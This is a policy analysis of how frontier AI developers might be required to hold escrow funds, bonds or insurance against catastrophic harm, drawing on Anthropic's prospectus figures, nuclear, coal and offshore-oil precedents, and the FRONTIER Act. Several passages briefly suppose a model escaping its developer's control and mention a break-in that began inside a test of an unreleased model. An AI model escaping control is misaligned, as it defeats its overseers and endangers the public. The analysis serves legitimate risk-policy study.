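Sureties face limits on how much they can promise to one customer. For bonds that protect the federal government, the US Treasury doesn't let a surety put more than 10% of its capital and surplus behind a single bond unless others share the risk. Under the same limit, a $10 billion bond for an AI developer would need sureties with a combined $100 billion of capital and surplus.

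AI-specific insurance cover is far smaller. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI's total cover is reportedly capped at roughly $300 million, about 3% of the damage from NotPetya.

CSIS explains the shortage with the Berliner criteria, a nine-part test that insurers have long used to judge whether they can cover a new risk. A 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, found that generative AI failed three of the nine outright. Insurers can't put a limit on the largest possible loss or tell how often losses will occur, and their customers know far more than they do about how the AI is being used. CSIS considers this gap in knowledge the most fundamental of the three failures.

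Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, most of which predate generative AI and so cover it by default. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to a report that CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but adds that few have reached customers' policies so far. If insurers start applying them widely, a hospital or bank that harms someone through an AI system may have no insurance to pay the claim, and the victim will have more reason to pursue the developer.

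Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a business could buy several billion dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers pool their incident records and agree on standards. But their forecast is for businesses that use AI agents, and in the same blueprint they advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could bring thousands of claims at once. They propose a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government support instead for attacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Faster growth in ordinary AI insurance would therefore do little to cover the losses a catastrophe fund is meant to pay.

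Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own position, warning in the prospectus for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, but insurers' behaviour supports this warning.

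### What developers have

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed view of the finances of a company that does little besides build frontier AI. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November 2026, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its value rose to about $2 trillion on the first day of trading. The sale should raise about $79.4 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

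Anthropic already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), or $131 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Adding the lower figure to the proceeds of the sale gives about $200 billion, more than three times the value of all catastrophe bonds.

Anthropic's operations were close to breaking even. They brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, the company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

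Anthropic has already committed most of its money. The amended prospectus disclosed about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for computing. Tully's analysis of the original version covers seven contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion, which is more than twice its cash. Some of the wider commitments depend on conditions such as how much computing capacity suppliers deliver, so Anthropic may spend less, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The payments also fall over many years, and the company expects revenue to meet much of the cost. Still, a regulator that wants money in a trust would find it easier to collect soon after a share sale than after several years of payments to suppliers.

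Sellers (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given indemnities that promise to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit. After a catastrophe, those parties could claim from Anthropic at the same time as the victims.

Less is public about OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

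| | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Disasters** | | |
| NotPetya, worldwide | About $10 billion | White House estimate |
| AI catastrophe scenario, direct damage only | About $100 billion | Trout and colleagues |
| Attack on payment systems, worldwide over five years | $3.5 trillion | Lloyd's scenario, 2023 |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | Cutler and Summers, 2020 |
| **Markets** | | |
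| Specialist AI policy, per customer | $25 million to $50 million | CSIS |
| OpenAI's reported insurance | About $300 million | CSIS |
| Catastrophe bonds for all dangers | About $60 billion | Market estimates, end of 2025 |
| Reinsurers' capital for all dangers | About $750 billion | Brokers' estimates, late 2025 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Revenue, at the third-quarter rate | About $68 billion a year | Financial Express |
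| Cash and short-term investments after the share sale | About $200 billion | Tully and Hindustan Times |
| Purchase and lease commitments | About $895 billion | Financial Express |
| Value at the offer price | $1.5 trillion | Oreskovic |

The Common Dreams article proposes that Congress require compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". On these figures, no developer could fund the worst of those harms, but the largest developers could set aside many times the losses from an attack like NotPetya.

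### What it costs to keep the money in place

If investors expect a 12% return on the money they put into a developer, and Treasury bills pay 4%, each dollar in escrow costs the developer 8 cents a year. A $1 billion escrow fund would cost $80 million a year, a $10 billion fund $800 million, and a $100 billion fund $8 billion. These costs would be about 0.1%, 1.2% and 12% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

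If a catastrophe that uses up the whole $10 billion fund has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected payout is $10 million a year. The developer would spend 80 times that amount to keep the money available.

A large escrow fund is a poor bargain as a way of compensating victims, so the case for it rests mainly on making developers more careful. Suppose the accident would cause $500 billion of harm. If it has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $500 million a year, and a fund that cost society $800 million a year wouldn't be worth having even if it eliminated the risk. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, and the fund would pay for itself by reducing the risk by 16%.

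The gap also shows why insurance is attractive. An insurer can use the same capital to cover an AI accident, a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake, because they are unlikely to happen in the same year, whereas money in escrow covers only one developer. Developers could get some of this benefit by sharing a fund. Five separate $10 billion funds would cost a total of $4 billion a year, and one shared $10 billion fund would cost $800 million. If each of the five developers had an independent 0.1% chance of an accident each year, two accidents would happen in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. But a flaw common to several models would make that much more likely. Sharing would also leave each developer with less of its own money at risk.

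Economists would dispute whether the $800 million is a real cost at all. Investors want 12% from an AI developer because its business is risky, but Treasury bills in a trust are not. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion raises another $10 billion and puts it all in escrow. Its shareholders now own $50 billion of risky business and $10 billion of very safe assets, so they should accept an average return of about 10.7% on the whole:

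(50 × 12% + 10 × 4%) / 60 ≈ 10.7%

On this view, which follows from Modigliani and Miller's 1958 work, the fund costs shareholders little more than its expected payout and the tax on its interest. At a 21% corporate tax rate, the tax would be $84 million a year, for a total of about $94 million instead of $800 million.

The argument works best for a developer that can raise money easily. Anthropic's share sale reportedly drew orders for several times the stock available, and the company already holds a lot of cash and short-term investments. Locking up $10 billion of it would cost little until the company needed the money for something else. A developer that can't raise more would have to cancel a training run or a data centre to fill its escrow account, and would lose whatever that project would have earned, so 8% could be too low for that company.

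A low carrying cost makes a large fund easier to justify, but it also weakens a charge based on reported risk. In the tier example, moving from the middle level to the lowest released $8 billion and saved the developer $640 million a year. At the lower carrying cost, the same move would save about $75 million a year. The developer would gain less by lying about its risk and less by making its model safer, though its owners could still lose the fund itself.

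### Reti and Weil's estimate

In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil estimated how much cover catastrophe bonds could provide, starting with what developers might be willing to pay. The leading developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, so Reti and Weil thought each might accept an annual premium of about $10 million, for a total of $50 million a year from five developers.

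Their price for the cover has two parts. Investors must recover their expected loss, which Reti and Weil put at 2% of the money a year, and they also want a reward for taking the risk. For a new and poorly understood danger, Reti and Weil set the reward at four to six times the expected loss:

price = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

At a price of 14%, $50 million buys about $357 million of cover, and at 10% it buys $500 million. They expect the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators made the bonds compulsory or investors became more confident. That much cover would cost developers $300 million to $700 million a year at the same prices.

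This calculation doesn't account for how much harm an AI system could do. Even the $500 million total would pay for only 2.5% of a $20 billion accident. Cover sized to that accident would cost one developer $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic could pay that with 3% to 4% of its revenue, but five developers with separate cover would need investors to put up $100 billion, more than the whole catastrophe bond market.

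The answer also depends heavily on the 2%. If investors believed the yearly chance of losing everything was 0.1%, the same formula would give a price of 0.5% to 0.7%, and $50 million would buy $7 billion to $10 billion of cover. Investors would be unlikely to accept so low a price for a danger nobody can measure, but a developer could still save a lot by convincing them that its risk was low.

At a 2% risk, catastrophe bonds are not clearly cheaper than escrow. Keeping $20 billion in escrow would cost $1.6 billion a year at the 8% rate, and the owners would also expect to lose $400 million a year from the fund. The total, $2 billion, is the same as the cost of the cheapest bond. At a 0.1% risk, the bond would cost $100 million to $140 million, compared with $1.62 billion for escrow.

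Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds didn't sell, it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators have assumed. But investors could also stay away because they already own plenty of AI shares or don't know how to price the bonds.

### A share of revenue

The 2026 tier table modelled on bank capital would require much larger sums. Its top tier sets the reserve at 20% to 35% of token revenue. If all of Anthropic's revenue counted as token revenue, and the regulator used the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, the company would need $13.6 billion to $23.7 billion. That is 7% to 12% of its cash, and holding it would cost $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion a year at the 8% rate.

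A reserve of that size would pay for another NotPetya, and the top of the range would cover the $20 billion accident. It would pay for between a seventh and a quarter of the $100 billion catastrophe. Anthropic could plausibly carry these large sums, which counts in the table's favour.

The regulator would have to choose carefully the period over which it measures revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. A reserve based on quarterly revenue would have risen by the same proportion in three months, whether or not the models had become more dangerous. A reserve based on revenue for the first nine months of the year, which was $33.24 billion, would be only $6.6 billion to $11.6 billion.

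### How nuclear power divides the bill

US nuclear law splits a loss too large for any one company into layers. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full damage a reactor might cause.

Under current rules, the operator of a large nuclear plant must first buy $500 million of private liability insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. (The often-quoted figure of $13 billion predates a 2023 inflation adjustment.) The operators owe nothing above that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

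After an accident, reactor owners pay this second layer in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor, which would raise about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years unless the government advanced the money.

No accident has yet drawn on the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, including the clean-up, so a similar accident in the United States could exhaust both layers several times over.

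Each AI developer would have to pay more than each nuclear reactor because there are so few developers. Ninety-five reactors can raise $15 billion at $158 million each, but five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. Anthropic could pay that from cash, but a developer worth $5 billion would lose more than half its value because of someone else's accident.

The cap on liability is the most disputed part of the scheme, because it leaves operators with no financial responsibility for damage above the second layer. Trout defends a cap for AI, arguing that premiums would otherwise be prohibitive and that companies can't pay more than they have. He would set it well above what developers could pay, and he doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make them more careful.

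That figure dates from 2024, and Anthropic has outgrown it. The company has about $200 billion in cash, and investors value its business at far more, so its owners could lose less under a $200 billion cap than under ordinary liability. A catastrophe would wipe out much of the share value, which narrows the difference, but a legislature that wanted a cap would still need to raise it as developers grew.

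### A public layer for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of coverage for frontier AI developers. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. The proposal draws on the Price-Anderson Act and on government support for terrorism, crop and flood insurance.

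Its middle tier differs from the one in nuclear law, under which reactor owners share the cost of a rare and very large accident. The AI pool would instead pay for smaller, more frequent losses, which the largest developers can already cover from revenue. It would be more useful if, like the nuclear pool, it sat above each developer's own fund and paid for catastrophes, because taxpayers would then have less to cover.

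CSIS also recommends a federal backstop for AI losses that hit many policyholders at once. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but introduce it in stages. CSIS is mainly concerned that businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it.

A backstop could make developers less careful if the government provided it for free. The US terrorism insurance programme charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers some of its costs afterwards through surcharges on policies. Suppose the government promised to pay the next $80 billion after a developer had paid the first $20 billion. The promise would be worth $80 million a year to a developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident, and $800 million a year to one with a 1% chance. Because the more dangerous developer would receive the larger subsidy, the government should charge a fee that reflects the risk, even though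 the risk is difficult to estimate.

| Layer | US nuclear power | *Reinsuring AI* | What current finances might support for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million of private insurance per site | Compulsory private insurance | $10 billion to $25 billion of its own money from a developer as rich as Anthropic, plus perhaps $0.5 billion of insurance or bonds |
| Second | About $15 billion from all reactor owners, mostly after an accident | Industry pool for recurring losses | Industry pool for catastrophes, with most of the money collected in advance |
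| Third | Whatever Congress decides | Federal reinsurance for extreme losses | Federal reinsurance, for a fee based on risk |

The last column is a judgement, and it would change quickly if a developer's finances changed. Anthropic could probably put $100 billion in escrow today, but that would take half its cash while it owes its suppliers several times that amount. A $25 billion fund would cost it at most about $2 billion a year to carry, or 3% of revenue. The private market contributes so little that, for now, the choice is mainly between developers' own money and the government's.

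### Smaller developers and open weights

A fund that Anthropic could afford might put a smaller company out of business. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion builds a model whose worst credible accident would cost $20 billion. A fund of just 10% of that would equal the start-up's entire value. If its investors wanted a 20% return, the carrying cost could be as high as $320 million a year, twice what a larger developer would pay at 8% for the same $2 billion fund.

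Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because the start-up is less able to pay damages than Anthropic and its accident would hurt people just as much. Larger developers might also move their riskiest work into small subsidiaries. It would be better to base the requirement on the accidents a model could cause in its current use. If the start-up began with a few hundred vetted customers and no connection to critical systems, it could hold less money at first and raise more as it expanded. A company that only builds products on another developer's model could rely on that developer's fund.

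Trout accepts that liability would make it harder for new companies to enter, but notes that some scholars expect the industry to end up with very few developers anyway. That expectation is a weak reason to add another barrier, especially one that incumbents could lobby to raise. He also argues that compulsory insurance would keep premiums down by spreading risk across more companies, but this would help a start-up only if an insurer were willing to cover it.

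For companies already at the frontier, computing costs far more than carrying a fund would. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. At that rate, the $800 million carrying cost of a $10 billion fund would add less than 5% to its annual computing bill. The requirement would most hurt a company or research group that had found a way to build a powerful model cheaply.

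The requirement is harder to meet for open-weight releases. A developer that sells access to its model can pay the carrying cost out of revenue and stop paying when it retires the model. A developer that releases the weights for free may earn nothing from the copies, and it can't retire them. If it had to keep $10 billion in place for five years after a release, the total cost could reach $4 billion. Few universities or non-profit groups could afford even a hundredth of that, and outside researchers would lose models they can study directly.

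A regulator could reduce the burden by counting only the harm a release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, another one gives them little extra help, and the requirement could be small. But this would reward developers for waiting until somebody else had released a dangerous model. It would also understate the total harm when many releases each add a little. The approach is easier to defend for models well behind the frontier, where the added danger is small. A developer that can't afford the fund for a model more capable than anything already public could instead give approved researchers access to the weights and hold money for the smaller set of accidents that could follow.

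## Write the requirement into law and keep it in force

Even an affordable requirement does little if the law lets developers fall short of it. The statute has to specify which companies must hold money, who approves the assessment that sets the amount, when the amount changes, and what happens to a developer that holds less than the required amount.

### Who must hold money, and who sets the amount

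The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would settle some of these questions for other purposes. It would impose reporting, publication and audit duties, but would not require companies to post a bond, fund an escrow account or buy insurance. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sort them into three tiers. A developer would reach either of the upper two tiers only if it and its affiliates together met both financial tests.

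| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model it deploys, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safeguards continuously |

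Counting affiliates stops a developer from avoiding the upper tiers by moving risky work into a small subsidiary. But a fund requirement limited to the top tier would miss small companies with dangerous models, so it should apply to every tier, with the amount each company must hold based on its assessed risk. For some companies, that amount could be zero.

The official running the scheme, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The inability to lower them will matter if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that European Union rules let regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. Regulators would need a similar power under a fund rule.

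A fund rule should also cover models that a developer uses only internally, as the FRONTIER Act does. The rival AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to others. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

The developer knows its model best, so it should write the assessment, but someone else should approve it. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. Each very large developer would hire one and give it access to records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk.

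Under the bill, the IVO must give a verdict but doesn't have to quantify the risks. It must still consider their probability and size, so Congress could require it to state its estimates or place the developer in a risk tier. The Commerce Department would then set the required amount. If the department missed its deadline, a high default amount should apply, because otherwise a developer could gain by dragging out the process.

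An IVO that approved a false assessment could lose its licence, but it would rarely have to pay victims. The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

### When the amount changes

Weil lists three events that should lead an insurer to reconsider a developer's policy: a new frontier training run, a switch from selling access to releasing weights, and the discovery of capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The insurer would not need to reconsider the policy after routine updates. The same list would work for a fund, along with a review at least once a year.

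Some changes, such as growth in the number of customers, are gradual. Weil points to workers' compensation insurance, where an employer pays a premium based on its expected payroll and settles any difference from its actual payroll at the end of the year. A developer could similarly fund its account for the use it expects and top it up each quarter if use grows faster.

A developer should have the money in place before it starts a new training run or releases a model's weights. Nobody can undo a release of weights if the developer then fails to pay. The FRONTIER Act has no automatic reassessment when a training run begins, so a fund rule would have to add one.

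Incidents are harder to handle because their timing is unpredictable. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on 1 March, and on 10 March the IVO decides that its earlier approval no longer holds. Under the bill, the IVO would have until 17 March to report this. The developer and the IVO would then exchange responses, which might not reach the Commerce Department until 7 April. If the required fund amount changed only after those responses arrived, it could be too low for five weeks. The rule could instead raise the amount by a set percentage as soon as the developer reported the escape, then correct it after the review.

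Automatically raising the required amount after an incident would give developers another reason not to report one. In an earlier example, an escape raised the amount from $25 billion to $50 billion, which cost the developer an extra $1 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to report an incident is up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The developer would save money by hiding the escape even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine, so a fund rule would need a much larger penalty.

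### What follows a shortfall

During the 1980s, US regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations stay open, hoping they would recover. Many lost more money, and the clean-up eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a set of restrictions that tighten as a bank's capital falls.

A bank whose total capital drops below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must submit a plan to restore it, limit its growth and stop paying dividends. Below 6%, it faces tougher measures, which can include a forced sale of shares or a merger. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or justify another course. A later rule adds a buffer above the minimum, and as a bank uses it up, the share of recent earnings it may pay out falls from 60% to 40%, then 20%, then zero.

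Limits on dividends would matter little to a developer that spends its cash on computing, but a halt to its next training run or release would hurt. For a developer that must hold $20 billion, the ladder might look like this.

| Money in the fund | What happens automatically |
|---|---|
| $20 billion or more | Nothing |
| $18 billion to $20 billion | The developer files a plan to refill the fund within 45 days and may not pay dividends or buy back shares |
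| $14 billion to $18 billion | It may not start a frontier training run or release a new model |
| $10 billion to $14 billion | It may not take on new customers or give existing models access to more systems |
| Less than $10 billion | It must withdraw its models from the uses that could cause the largest accidents |

The thresholds are illustrative, but a developer facing a halt would raise the missing money quickly if it could, because the halt would cost far more. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a halt that idled half of its capacity would waste about $25 million a day. Filling a $4 billion gap would cost less than $1 million a day at an 8% carrying cost.

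A developer that couldn't keep selling to its existing customers might find it even harder to refill the fund. The ladder of restrictions therefore limits growth first and leaves existing sales alone until the shortfall is large. It should also exempt security, monitoring and safety research at every step. Otherwise a developer short of money might have to stop the work that keeps its existing models under control.

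A ladder of this kind is triggered only by a shortfall in the developer's fund, so it would not stop a fully funded developer that was about to cause a catastrophe. Prompt corrective action likewise did nothing to stop Silicon Valley Bank from failing in March 2023, because the bank still counted as well capitalised shortly beforehand.

For that situation, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals if the danger remained. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes verification organisations, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A funding ladder would provide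 some of these. An unfavourable report from an IVO would raise the required amount, and the developer would have to find the money or stop expanding.

### Attaching the requirement to the FRONTIER Act

Weil suggests amending the FRONTIER Act to connect verification to compulsory insurance. The bill already provides for licensed verifiers, federal oversight and audits of the largest developers. In his version, insurers would take over the verifiers' role or hire specialist firms to do the testing.

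The amendment would also have to state that the bill's immunity clause doesn't excuse an insurer licensed as an IVO from paying claims under its own policy, because an insurer might otherwise argue that it does. IVOs must be independent of the AI industry, so a mutual owned by developers probably couldn't get a licence, but it could hire an IVO. The bill doesn't give victims a new right to sue developers, so the insurance would pay only when existing law made a developer liable.

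The ladder also needs an amendment. Under one clause of the bill, federal officials can restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A halt because a developer lacks the required funds has a different basis, but the developer could argue in court that the real reason was the model's danger. The clause exempts only laws that expressly refer to it, so the fund rule should include that reference.

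Congress may not pass the bill in its present form. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). The text of those revisions had not appeared a week later.

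If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation but warns that divided government makes the legislation's scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The sponsors would have a better opportunity to add a fund requirement to a new bill than to the current one in the last weeks of the old Congress.

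No state frontier AI law in force appears to require developers to hold loss-absorbing funds. CSIS compared the California, New York and Illinois laws with other state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary commitments, and found that they share the duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. None of those duties requires a developer to show that it could pay for an accident.

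The FRONTIER Act might limit a state that wanted to go further. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A plain requirement to post $10 billion seems to fall outside all three areas. But a state that made developers hire an outside assessor to set the amount would be regulating audits, so it might only be able to require a fixed sum unrelated to risk. Trahan's revisions would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does.

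### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Even after a legislature passes a strong requirement, officials can waive most of it. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post bonds for the cost of restoring the land they mine. But if a company passes a financial test, the law lets states instead accept a "self-bond", which is the company's own promise to pay.

Coal prices then fell, and three of the largest producers went bankrupt: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had more than $2 billion of self-bonds, and these promises were worth least when the states needed them.

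Wyoming had tried to act before the first bankruptcy. In May 2015 the state told Alpha that it no longer passed the test and had 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. Wyoming then settled for a priority claim on up to $61 million of Alpha's assets, and later accepted a similar claim of $75 million for Arch's $486 million of self-bonds. Each claim covered only about 15% of the company's self-bonds.

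Taxpayers avoided most of the cost because the mines kept operating and the restructured businesses later replaced the self-bonds with outside guarantees. Victims of an AI catastrophe could not count on a similar outcome, since the accident might put the developer out of business. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding.

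Wyoming's experience also shows why a regulator should collect early. Demanding the missing money from a weak company may bankrupt it, so officials have a reason to wait, and waiting increases the public's exposure.

### The offshore oil rule

Companies that drill for oil in US federal waters must eventually plug their wells and remove their platforms. The government can require financial assurance for this work, but for years it waived this requirement for companies that looked financially strong. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office reported that the work was expected to cost about $38.2 billion in the Gulf of Mexico. The government held or had required about $2.9 billion of assurance and had waived about $33 billion.

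Officials announced stricter requirements in 2016, and the next administration put most of them on hold in 2017. By 2023 the government held about $3.5 billion against clean-up costs of $40 billion to $70 billion.

In April 2024 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management issued a rule that would generally require companies without an investment-grade credit rating to provide more financial assurance, unless the oil and gas left in their fields was worth at least three times the clean-up cost. The agency expected to collect another $6.9 billion over three years. With the $3.5 billion it already held, that would have covered between 15% and 26% of the total clean-up cost.

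Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi sued along with industry groups, which argued that the cost would drive smaller producers out of business. In May 2025, before the three years were up, the Interior Department announced that it would revise the rule to free up billions of dollars for drilling. The department planned to demand less when a financially strong former owner could be made to pay.

That approach relies on an unusual rule in offshore law that keeps companies responsible for cleaning up wells they have sold. When Fieldwood Energy went bankrupt in 2020, many of its wells had previously belonged to Apache, a larger company, which estimated that it might have to spend $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion on them. Taxpayers pay only if no former owner can. An AI developer usually has no former owner to cover its liabilities, so waiving the fund requirement would leave victims or the public with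 the loss.

The offshore requirement was easy to weaken because it depended on agency rules and officials' discretion. A statute for AI could set the minimum amount and the payment dates, so that only Congress could change them. A short payment schedule would also help, because it is harder for a new administration to return money already in an irrevocable trust than to waive payments companies have yet to make.

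### Does paying become permission?

Critics of financial requirements worry that a company that has paid will feel entitled to take the risk. An experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini published in 2000 provides some evidence for this. When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as a service they could buy.

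If officials treated the fund as permission to take the risk, a frontier developer would pay far too little for that permission. Suppose the developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm and keeps $10 billion in escrow. Carrying the fund at 8% would cost $800 million a year, and the expected loss from it would add $100 million. The developer would therefore pay $900 million a year to impose $5 billion of expected harm on everyone else.

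Defenders can answer that the developer may impose the same risk today without any fund, and that having $10 billion at stake gives its owners another reason to be careful. This answer works only if the fund leaves every other legal duty in place, so the statute should say that a full fund does not authorise a release or protect a developer in court.

### Would the fund replace safety rules?

A legislature might pass a fund requirement and decide that it has dealt with AI risk. Regulators could then lose the staff and expertise they need to write safety rules later. Trout calls this kind of crowding out a justified concern, but he argues that private and public regulation can also strengthen each other.

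Trout's best example comes from nuclear power, where the industry's own inspection body once forced out two top executives of a plant owner by sharing damaging information with the public regulator. The inspectors' criticism was effective because a government agency could act on it. Trout also notes that insurers supported airbags before lobbying the government to require them, so private experience can lead to public rules.

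These examples show that the two kinds of regulation can work together where the public regulator is already strong, but they are weaker evidence about a new AI agency. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department charge developers fees to run its registration system, but it provides no similar fee for checking their safety. A fund rule could include a separate levy to pay for public inspectors. If a developer held a $10 billion fund at a carrying cost of 8% a year, a levy of 5% of that cost would raise $40 million a year.

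### Would the government enforce it?

A government that depends on a developer might exempt it from the requirement before an accident or rescue it afterward. Expecting a rescue makes people less careful, a problem economists call charity hazard. Trout argues that this problem arises only when a disaster is large enough to prompt an emergency response and the government feels it must save the industry. He thinks the second condition increasingly applies to frontier AI.

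Besides a bailout, a government could help a developer with contracts, cheap loans, or emergency work that the developer never pays for. Trout found little such help after the Deepwater Horizon spill, although BP relied on public emergency services whose costs it later had to cover. He also points out that a disaster could provoke a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue.

Owners who expect a government rescue have less reason to avoid a disaster, and a fund restores some of that incentive. Suppose owners have $50 billion in the business and $10 billion in escrow, and face a 1% yearly chance of losing both. Their expected loss is $600 million a year. If they think the government would save the business half the time, the expected loss falls to $350 million. Without the fund, it would fall from $500 million to $250 million. Owners would lose the $10 billion even if the government saved the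 business, unless it also refunded the escrow. The statute could forbid refunds and require any rescue to wipe out existing shareholders first, though a later Congress could change both rules in an emergency.

Exemption is the more likely failure, judging by coal and offshore oil, where officials waived financial assurance for years because companies looked strong. A frontier developer with defence contracts would have even better arguments for a waiver. A complete ban on waivers might not survive an emergency, such as a shortfall at a company whose models run hospitals. The law could instead make waivers public, limit them to 90 days and charge the developer the carrying cost it avoids. A developer excused from holding $8 billion would then still pay at a rate of $640 million a year, so the waiver would give it more time without saving it money. These rules wouldn't help if officials quietly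 accepted a lower risk assessment instead of granting a waiver.

### Developers based abroad

If the rule covered only American companies, a developer could avoid it by moving abroad, and foreign rivals would have lower costs. The FRONTIER Act covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States. A fund rule could use the same test and require the money to be held in a US trust, so that victims could reach it without a foreign court's help.

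Shipping law offers a way to enforce the requirement. Since the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, owners or operators of large ships have had to prove they can pay for a spill before using US ports, and the Coast Guard can turn away or detain ships without that proof. The government could similarly bar American companies from buying access to a foreign model whose developer has no fund.

A government can enforce its rules on foreign ships when they enter its ports, but it has no similar checkpoint for published model weights. If a foreign developer with no US business releases a model's weights for free, Americans can download them, and the US government has no sales to block and perhaps no assets to seize. It could require cloud companies that host the model to hold money for the harm the model might do. That would cover businesses using the model through a US cloud, but not a criminal running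 a copy on his own machines abroad.

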